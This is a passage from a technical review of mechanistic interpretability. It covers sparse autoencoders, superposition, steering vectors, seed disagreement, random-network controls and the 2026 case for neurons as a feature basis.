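In one experiment, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso isolated the effect of overlap by varying the number of dimensions from 256 to 1,536 while keeping the features' statistics the same. Most designs reconstructed the data less well as overlap increased. The exception was an SAE with a matching pursuit encoder, which reconstructed the data better even though its latents matched the true features less well.

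The success of the five-step encoder does not necessarily contradict this, because Nelson and colleagues gave the SAE a latent for every feature. In *SynthSAEBench*, most features have no latent of their own, and a flexible encoder can combine overlapping latents to approximate them. A better encoder may therefore help when the dictionary is large enough but do harm when it is too small.

### The diffuse phase

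Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, found a setup in which ordinary SAEs recovered almost nothing. The data had 256 random features in 64 dimensions. Each feature was present with probability 1/32 and had a strength between 1 and 2. In some versions, some features occurred only with a parent feature. The SAEs had a ReLU, an ℓ1 penalty and 256 or 512 latents. Plascencia trained 20 SAEs from different starting points in each of ten settings.

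None of the 200 SAEs recovered the whole dictionary or had a latent that met the criterion for a merger of two features. They reconstructed the data almost perfectly, but with 10 to 28 times the true density of active units. The median feature's best cosine with any latent averaged between 0.47 and 0.73, depending on the setting, compared with about 0.34 for random directions. Of 51,200 possible matches between a feature and its own latent, only 215 reached a cosine of 0.95. Plascencia calls this outcome the "diffuse phase".

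Doubling the number of training steps in the setting with the best median raised that median only from 0.727 to 0.729. Plascencia also trained 3,300 SAEs across a full grid of 165 settings with a faster optimiser, and again none recovered the dictionary, though a third of them had only 128 latents and could not have done so. Increasing the number of latents from 256 to 512 had a larger effect on exact matches than anything else, but raised the matched share only from 0.1% to 3.6%.

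With these settings, a one-layer encoder would make many errors even if it used the true feature directions. When no feature depends on a parent, about eight features are active in each sample, and their interference with any other feature has a standard deviation of about 0.54. An encoder with the true directions and a threshold of 1 would miss about a fifth of the active features and fire for about eight absent ones.

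This also gives a dense code a lower training loss than the true features. Latents in opposite pairs along 64 perpendicular axes reconstruct the data exactly, and their activations add only about 0.28 to the loss at the largest penalty in the experiment, 0.01. A one-layer encoder with the true features would leave a reconstruction loss of about 1, even if it correctly identified which features were present, because interference distorts their strengths. Plascencia leaves open whether the encoder or the optimiser is responsible, and this calculation suggests that it is the encoder.

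The experiment used one random dictionary and a single basic design, so it does not show that SAEs generally fail at four features per dimension.

### Directions that match but latents that do not fire

Most of these tests compare directions, but someone who uses an SAE to monitor a network also needs the right latent to fire. Bal tested whether recovering a feature's direction ensures this, using a toy network that compressed 32 features of decreasing importance into eight neurons and kept 22 of them. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents on the hidden activations and counted a feature as recovered if the absolute cosine between its direction and some latent's decoder direction was at least 0.90.

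With k = 13 active latents, the SAEs recovered only 11% of the 22 features. With k = 4, they recovered all of them, but their reconstruction error was 34 times higher.

Bal then intervened on each matched latent, either switching it off when its feature was present or adding more of its direction. Switching the latent off had no effect for two of the 22 matched latents in a well-trained SAE, and for 17 in a deliberately degraded one. These latents never fired when the features they were supposed to represent were present, even though one had a cosine of 0.9998 with its feature.

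Opposite pairs of features explain some of these cases. If the network stores two features as f and −f, a latent that points along f has an absolute cosine of 1 with both. It fires for the first feature but never for the second, so switching it off has no effect when only the second is present. Subtracting its direction still strengthens the second feature, so the latent can be used to steer that feature but not to monitor it. A signed cosine would have revealed the mismatch. Other latents failed because their activations were not among the k largest that TopK keeps, which happened mainly in the degraded SAE.

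Bal also tested a published SAE for GPT-2 small on 83 hand-written concepts. Only seven had a matching latent, and one of those latents had no causal effect. Seven latents are too few to estimate how common the problem is in real models.

### Which orthonormal results survive

In the table below, a result "weakens" if it needs extra conditions once features outnumber dimensions.

| Result for orthonormal features | Status | What changes |
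|---|---|---|
| With equal variances, the covariance does not reveal the features | Carries over | Three features at 120° also give equal variance in every direction |
| Independent Gaussian coefficients hide the features | Carries over | Rotating the coefficients still leaves the data's distribution unchanged |
| Low reconstruction error does not prove recovery | Carries over | Opposite pairs of latents along any perpendicular axes reconstruct everything |
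| Too few latents, a wrong L0 or a hierarchy can produce wrong latents | Carries over | Interference adds further errors |
| Independent non-Gaussian coefficients identify the features | Weakens | Opposite features can be indistinguishable from one signed feature |
| Efficient recovery is possible with a constant fraction of features active | Weakens | The guarantee of Arora and colleagues allows roughly √d active features |
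| Accurate directions give accurate coefficients | Weakens | The encoder may need several steps, or very sparse inputs |
| Fᵀx equals the coefficients | Fails | Every overlapping active feature adds interference |
| Whitening makes independent features perpendicular | Fails | More than d directions cannot all be perpendicular |
| The sparsest projections are the features | Fails | They can be perpendicular to features instead |
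| The fourth moment singles out the features | Fails | It can be the same in every direction, even with sparse coefficients |

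## Whether real networks have a true feature basis

In the toy model, the features exist because the experimenter chose them. Nobody chose the features of a trained network, so anyone who wants to apply the model's results to one has to defend five premises:

1. Activation vectors are sums of feature directions.
2. Each feature occupies a single direction.
3. The coefficients are sparse and vary independently enough for the data to determine the directions.
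4. The method in use finds those directions.
5. The network computes with them.

If activations are sums of single directions, a dictionary exists, and if the coefficients also vary enough, only one dictionary fits the data. An SAE may still not find it, and even the right dictionary could describe the activations without describing how the network works. The word "basis" is used loosely in this debate, because a network with more features than dimensions has an overcomplete dictionary instead.

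### Do feature directions add up?

The evidence that activations are sums of directions is mostly practical. Linear classifiers can read many concepts from a language model's activations, and adding a chosen vector to the activations, called steering, often changes the model's behaviour as intended. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, accepts this evidence but argues that it doesn't justify treating directions as concepts.

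Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, depending on the vector's length. One task was to write text with negative sentiment. If length measured only the intensity of one concept, a longer vector should produce more of the same behaviour. Hewitt also found two vectors that steer towards different tasks but whose sum steers towards an unrelated third. If features composed by addition, the sum should have combined the two behaviours.

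Hewitt sees no reason to call vectors from SAEs more natural than vectors found by gradient descent. One could object that the gradient-descent vectors are unnatural and that real features would behave better, but Hewitt asks anyone who relies on this distinction to define it.

Under one definition, taken from the toy model, a vector is natural if it is a column of F. Any other vector is a blend of columns. Even if x = Fs holds exactly, a blend can behave like Hewitt's because later layers may respond non-linearly to the coefficients. For example, let v = 0.8f₁ + 0.6f₂, and suppose the network performs task A when the coefficient of f₁ exceeds 3, but switches to task B when the coefficient of f₂ exceeds 6. If both coefficients start at zero, adding 5v raises them to 4 and 3, so the network performs A. Adding 12v instead raises them to 9.6 and 7.2, so it performs B.

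Hewitt's experiments are therefore compatible with linear representation, but they show that successful steering with a vector is poor evidence that the vector is a feature. The reply also has a weakness, because for a real network this definition of "natural" assumes that the disputed dictionary exists.

Hewitt also cites a case in which training itself produced the non-linearity. Recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence represented positions in an "onion-like" way, using different scales rather than different directions. The premise is false for these networks, but they are much less like current language models than the networks in Hewitt's own experiments are. Hewitt also grants that some directions in language models may be truly linear.

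### Features that fill a plane

A representation can be linear without giving every feature its own direction. Take the days of the week, which some language models arrange in a circle. Suppose that the model represents day k, numbered from 0 to 6, by the point

(cos(2πk/7), sin(2πk/7))

in some plane of the activation space, and that all seven days are equally common. The variance is then 1/2 in every direction within the plane, and the average fourth power of the projection is 3/8 in every direction. No moment below the seventh distinguishes one direction from another. The theorem of independent component analysis doesn't help either, because the two coordinates depend on each other. Once we know the first, the second can take at most two values.

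One response is to let a feature occupy several dimensions:

x = F₁s₁ + F₂s₂ + …,

where each Fᵢ is now a matrix with a few perpendicular columns and each sᵢ is a short list of numbers. For any rotation R inside the plane of the days, F₁s₁ = (F₁R)(Rᵀs₁). The data may determine the plane, but the axes inside it remain arbitrary, so the "true basis" becomes a list of subspaces. A note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread takes roughly this view. It treats mathematical linearity as a much deeper property than one-dimensionality, and predicts that most interpretability research could adapt to multi-dimensional features with little change. If representations turned out not to be linear even in this wider sense, researchers would have to start again.

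An SAE would probably use one latent per day of the week instead. Neighbouring days are 51° apart, so their cosine is 0.62, and a latent that points at Monday with a threshold between 0.62 and 1 fires only on Mondays. This description is exact and needs one active latent per input, whereas both of the plane's coordinates are non-zero on nearly every day. But it uses seven features for two dimensions, and it treats Monday and Tuesday as separate items even though they are neighbours in the plane.

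The activations alone don't determine whether the days of the week are better described as a circle or as seven directions. The circle is the better description if later layers add three days to Monday by rotating the plane, but seven directions may be better if separate neurons respond to separate days. Experiments by Michaud and colleagues showed that a circle of continuous values is harder for SAEs.

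### Does the data single out one dictionary?

Features in language are not independent. They occur together and form hierarchies, so the sparsest dictionary may differ from the one that generated the data. But uniqueness doesn't require independence, since the theorem of Peng and colleagues relies instead on features occurring in sufficiently varied combinations.

They illustrate the idea with vocabulary. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might coin one word for the pair. To describe a tree on its own, that person would then need a second word meaning "without the pavement", so separate words for "tree" and "pavement" are more efficient. This argument depends on trees sometimes appearing without a pavement. In the earlier example of "animal" and "dog", "dog" never occurs without "animal", so there is less reason to have separate features.

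If x = Fs, switching to different texts changes how often each coefficient is active but does not change F, so SAEs trained on different texts should find many of the same directions. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs on five kinds of text and found that pairs of them shared 26 to 59% of their features. For principal components, the figure was mostly 0% and never above 15%.

If the features were perpendicular and their coefficients were uncorrelated and had clearly different variances, PCA would recover the same directions from every collection. It does not, so these embeddings violate at least one of these conditions, under which the orthonormal problem is easiest.

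Peng and colleagues also extend the theory to hierarchies. As an SAE grows, a general feature may disappear because narrower latents replace it, but the theory predicts that it will return in a larger SAE. They tested this on hierarchies of prefixes, places and species. Recovery at every level was best at one of the two largest SAE sizes, and in some cases recovery of a parent feature fell before it rose. This is a partial answer to the problem of absorption, though it comes from two text-embedding models.

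Hu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Atoms in Neural Networks*, propose a direct criterion for a network's basic units. Let μ be the largest overlap between two units and K the largest number active at once. They require

μ < 1/(2K − 1),

which is a rearrangement of the earlier condition for reading coefficients with a threshold. They call the degree to which a dictionary meets this condition its "stability", and the share of variance it explains its "fidelity". Their preferred SAE has signed latents with learned thresholds. On six layers of Gemma-2-2B with Wikipedia text, it averaged 97% fidelity and almost 100% stability, compared with 89% and 39% for a TopK SAE. The neuron axes had high fidelity but low stability. Hu and colleagues measure overlap with an inner product derived from the activations, under which even perpendicular axes can overlap.

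If a dictionary meets the "stability" condition, no input has two different sparse descriptions in that dictionary. The name is confusing because the condition has nothing to do with agreement between training runs. Another dictionary could meet the condition equally well, so a high score does not show that the units are the true ones.

### Different seeds, different dictionaries

If a network has a true dictionary and SAEs find it, two SAEs trained on the same activations should agree. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They trained two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents each on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order, changing only the random seed for the initial weights. They then paired the latents one to one, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted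 a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. Among nine SAEs, about 35% of the latents in any one still had no match in the other eight. In an SAE with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30% of the latents were shared. The shared proportion rose with longer training and fell as the SAEs became wider or had more active latents. It was higher for SAEs with an ℓ1 penalty than for TopK SAEs.

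Some of the unshared latents were interpretable, so a single training run misses features that people can understand. One fired on definite articles and similar words in legal and other formal language, and a written description predicted its activity with a score of 0.91 out of 1. Its closest match in the other SAE was a latent for punctuation and short linking words, with a similarity of only 0.27.

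Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's dictionary is a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a complete list of the features that the model uses. The second half of that conclusion is well supported. But the differences between dictionaries from different runs don't show that there is no true dictionary. Paulo and Belrose attribute these differences to the many local optima of the training loss, and training can miss a true dictionary even when one exists. In the synthetic test by Nelson and colleagues, TopK SAEs from different runs learned different dictionaries even though the data had a single true one.

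Agreement between SAEs would not prove that a true feature basis exists, since two SAEs can make the same absorption errors. SAEs trained with an ℓ1 penalty agree more with each other, but for the same reason this does not prove that their latents are more accurate.

SAEs agree less as they get wider, which is harder to reconcile with a true dictionary, because wider SAEs have room for more of the true features. Peng and colleagues would expect SAEs to agree on common features and differ on rare ones. Paulo and Belrose's results only partly fit this. The latents that fired least often were the least likely to recur in other runs, but many unshared latents fired more often than the shared ones.

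### Rotations between separately trained networks

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compares separately trained networks rather than SAEs trained from different seeds on one network, and claims that the networks have the same features in rotated coordinates. McCann compares the residual streams of nine Pythia-70m models trained from different seeds. The residual stream is the running total to which every layer of a transformer adds its output, and it has 512 dimensions in this model.

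An SAE trained on one copy failed badly on the others. From the third layer onwards, its reconstructions were worse on average than simply predicting the mean activation. McCann then ran the same text through two copies, which gave matching sets of activations A₁ and A₂, and found the rotation R that minimises

‖A₂R − A₁‖.

After this one change of coordinates, the SAE from the first copy explained 85 to 99% of the variance in the second. The rotations had the eigenvalues and distance from the identity that one would expect of a random rotation.

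Mixing would produce this pattern, in which every network has similar features but at arbitrary angles to the axes. However, good reconstruction is weak evidence that the features match. In a smaller network that McCann trained to track nested brackets, an SAE explained 94 to 98% of the variance of Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations, even though such noise contains no recoverable features. A rotation that aligned only the covariances of two networks' activations might therefore give almost as good a reconstruction.

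A stricter test is whether the same latent fires on the same words in both networks. The average correlation between a latent's activations in the two networks was between 0.01 and 0.08 before the rotation, depending on the layer, and between 0.25 and 0.44 after it. The rotation thus accounts for part of the difference between the networks, but far from all of it.

One of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. SAEs trained separately on different copies had decoder directions that matched with an average cosine of 0.91 to 0.93 before any rotation. If the features had rotated at random, the best match among 4,096 directions would have a cosine of about 0.16. The SAEs may have matched because they started from the same random directions and moved very little. Paulo and Belrose warn of a similar problem with Gemma Scope, whose SAEs all started from the same random seed,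 and suspect that the shared seed inflated another group's matches between layers.

Even if the rotation claim is right, it cannot explain the disagreement that Paulo and Belrose found, because both of their SAEs received identical activations.

### Dictionaries for networks that have learned nothing

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on networks with random weights. They replaced all the weights in Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with Gaussian noise of the same mean and variance. In other versions, they kept the trained embeddings or used the model as it was before training. As a control, they used the trained model but replaced each token's embedding with fresh noise every time the token appeared, so that no token had a consistent representation.

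A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent, then used it to judge which words in a text had activated the latent. In the largest model, the scores for these judgments overlapped between trained and random networks, while those for the control were close to chance. In the smallest models, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained ones. Reconstruction quality was also often similar for trained and random networks.

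The toy model offers an explanation. Even in a random network, each token has its own fixed embedding vector. At the input, each activation vector is therefore a single column of a large dictionary, so x = Fs with one active coefficient. If the random layers preserve some of this structure, an SAE that learns one latent per token has recovered the features correctly. Heap and colleagues suggest something similar but leave open whether random networks only preserve sparse structure or also create it.

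Their measure of token variety supports this account. In trained networks, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, as expected of more abstract features. In random networks, most latents responded to only one or a few tokens at every depth. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess, in which SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suspect that language differs because its sparse units, such as rare words, already carry meaning.

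These results are compatible with SAEs finding real features. A random network may well satisfy the first four premises, but it fails the fifth because it doesn't use the features for any useful task. Neither activation statistics nor descriptions that match the activations can show that a network uses a feature.

### Looking for features in the weights

Interventions give more direct evidence that a network uses a feature, though they also have pitfalls. Bal's toy experiments showed that a latent can match a feature's direction and still never fire when that feature is present. Another approach is to start from the weights, since they determine what the network computes.

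*Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) applies the search for high kurtosis to the weights of single neurons. A neuron has an output vector w, and multiplying w by the network's unembedding matrix U gives one score for every token in the vocabulary. If the neuron strongly promotes a few related words and has little effect on the rest, these scores have high kurtosis. The method needs no data because this kurtosis is an average over tokens, not over samples as in the earlier derivation.

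Their method, ROTATE, looks for a rotated version v of the neuron's vector that minimises

−λ log(1 + Kurt(vU)) + 1 − cos(w, v).

The logarithmic term rewards high kurtosis, and the remaining terms penalise moving far from the original neuron. After finding one direction, the method masks the tokens that contributed most to its kurtosis and repeats the search. Fifty rounds give up to 50 "vocabulary channels" per neuron.

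To check the channels, a language model described each one and wrote 40 examples that matched the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the matching examples activated the neuron significantly more strongly than the others did. The table gives the proportion of channels that passed, for 100 neurons in each layer.

| Method | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 18 | Llama-3.1-8B, layer 22 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 4 | Gemma-2-2B, layer 18 |
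|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Better of two SAE baselines | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Random | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

Removing a channel from a neuron's weights also suppressed the corresponding part of the neuron's behaviour and left the rest largely intact. The comparison with SAEs is slightly uneven because the SAEs were trained to reconstruct the residual stream, not to decompose neurons. A standard ICA algorithm did no better than chance on Gemma, so high kurtosis alone is not enough. ROTATE also depends on the vocabulary as a reference frame and works best in the middle and late layers, where the weights are most closely related to output words.

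The channels all have to stay near the same neuron, so they overlap and do not form an orthonormal basis. They are better seen as evidence that the weights contain meaningful directions finer than a neuron.

### The 2026 case for neurons

Several groups argued in 2026 that neurons are a reasonable basis. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that can choose the right verb form, for example "are" after "The parents" and "is" after "The parent". They ranked the units by their estimated effect on this choice, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced every other unit's activation with its average.

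About 200 neurons were enough for almost perfect performance, so the neuron circuits were about as sparse as circuits built from SAE latents. Earlier comparisons had favoured SAEs partly because those comparisons used the output of the MLP block, after a matrix has mixed the neurons together. Circuits in that output were about 100 times larger than circuits in the neurons' activations. A better way of estimating each unit's effect closed the remaining gap between neurons and SAEs. The sentences came from simple templates, though, so the result may not carry over to more complicated behaviour.

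Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity on ordinary text. In Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, setting the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of the neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, although the comparison was with random text, which makes the test easy.

inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity measurement on 23 models and allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew. But the number of neurons needed rose about twentyfold between the smallest and the largest. Larger models are therefore sparser in relative terms, while a full account of any one prediction involves more neurons.

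Cammarata makes the most ambitious case. Almost no neurons in the last layer of the original Inception v1 were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network at the same size and on the same data, but with newer architectural improvements, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had coarser neurons, such as one for cars in general instead of several for particular kinds of car, but these neurons didn't combine unrelated things.

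Cammarata attributes much of the remaining untidiness to neurons that develop in small steps. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might call it polysemantic. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks even the famous neuron for cats and cars may have a single role, because it responds to a V shape common to both.

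The same summary quotes two sceptics. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Cammarata admits that the share of neurons with one main job depends on the threshold for weak activations and on what counts as one thing. The standard is fairly generous if "do it yourself" and "iy" count as one job because a path of small steps connects them.

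Shone and Dunlap used a narrower test, checking which concepts a neuron adds to the residual stream when it fires. They found two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when moved to most other layers. They read the outputs with the J-lens, a linear map that Anthropic computes by averaging derivatives over many token positions. Some positions add a lot of noise to that average, so the 1% figure depends on how reliable the lens is.

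Facts were spread across more neurons than concepts were. Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, although most of these neurons represented something related to the fact. So single neurons are interpretable, but they are not the units in which the model stores facts.

Unlike MLP neurons, the axes of the residual stream have no non-linearity acting on them individually. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (*Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, 2026) tested whether these axes are special in 12 language models. They ran 627 sentences through pairs of models, matched each axis of one model with the most strongly correlated axis of the other, and measured the correlation on held-out sentences. They repeated the test after randomly rotating one model's coordinates.

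The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, so more than nine tenths of the agreement between models remained. The correlation was higher with the original axes in all 12 pairs. These axes also matched brain activity and linguistic properties slightly better than rotated ones did. But the best rotation that de Varda and colleagues could find did better still, so they call the original axes "partially canonical". This weak preference for the original axes could easily occur alongside the nearly random rotations that McCann reports.

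### Does this count against superposition, or only against mixing?

A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, because mixing can also produce one. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists two further causes: non-linear representations, and representations that combine parts without having features.

The reverse inference also fails, because a transformer has at least two spaces to consider. In an MLP block's hidden layer, every neuron has its own dimension. If each neuron has one function, and neurons with different functions don't share features, the layer has little mixing and no more features than dimensions. The findings on clean neurons are therefore direct evidence against both mixing and superposition in that space. Cammarata's observation that small networks develop coarser neurons is particularly relevant, because superposition predicts that they would combine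 unrelated features instead.

The residual stream is much more crowded. As Shone and Dunlap (2026) explain in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, each neuron adds its activation times one fixed vector to the stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 14,336 neurons each, or 458,752 in total, and its residual stream has 4,096 dimensions. That makes 112 output vectors per dimension, or 3.5 for a single layer, so these vectors cannot all be perpendicular.

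If every neuron represented exactly one feature, and most of these features were different, the residual stream would need superposition because it would have to hold far more features than it has dimensions. Many neurons may represent nearly the same feature, but this overlap would have to reduce the number of features by a factor of more than 100 to make superposition unnecessary.

The case for neurons as the feature basis, rather than mixtures of features, is therefore strongest inside MLP layers. The axes of the residual stream are only slightly special, so mixing is still the norm there. Whether the stream also contains superposition depends on how many distinct features it carries, and that number can't be found by counting the roles of individual neurons.

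### Three meanings of "true"

In the toy model, the true dictionary is the one that generated the data. A transformer's residual stream also has such a dictionary. Apart from the embeddings and the output of the attention layers, the stream is the sum of each neuron's output vector multiplied by its activation. These vectors are already known, so we would not need dictionary learning if we only wanted the dictionary that generated the stream.

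People who believe in a true basis usually mean something stronger: a set of features that describes the activations sparsely, recurs wherever one looks, and corresponds to what the network computes. Peng and colleagues defend the first two parts, and their theory makes predictions that could have failed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, defend the third, arguing that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract, and that these explanations should be causal and falsifiable. But one part can hold without the others. A random network has sparse, recoverable features but computes nothing with them, and the sparsest description of a trained network may merge features that later layers use separately.

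Another view is that different bases serve different purposes. Shone and Dunlap found that, on safety tasks, steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering with trained methods, but neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons are a natural choice for tracing how a model computes something, while a learned direction may be better for detecting a concept spread across many neurons. De Varda and colleagues distinguish axes that recur across models from axes that match interpretable properties, which also supports this view because an axis could have one of these traits without the other.

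Hu and colleagues found a similar mismatch between a network's units and human concepts. They compared their learned units with HowNet, a database that breaks word meanings into elementary parts. A few units each matched a single part, but most parts corresponded to combinations of units from several layers. Someone studying how economically the network represents information would therefore choose different units from someone looking for human concepts.

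Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has also shifted away from fully decomposing models into components, partly towards research that describes models' cognition at different levels of abstraction. The main reasons are practical, above all the need to monitor current models and investigate their misbehaviour, so the decision is not evidence that a full decomposition is impossible.

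The most modest position is that a dictionary is only a useful description. Paulo and Belrose hold this view of SAEs, and it fits Hewitt's advice to judge interventions by strong evaluations instead of assuming linearity. It avoids premises that nobody can check, but it leaves two findings unexplained. In a second training run, 30 to 42% of latents recurred with a cosine of 0.7, a match that practically never occurs by chance in hundreds of dimensions. SAEs trained on quite different texts also shared many features. These overlaps suggest that something in the activations must be guiding which features SAEs learn.

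Judging a latent only by its usefulness also misses some errors. The latent for words that start with S was an inaccurate description of the network because it did not activate on "short", even if nobody ever needed it to activate on that word.
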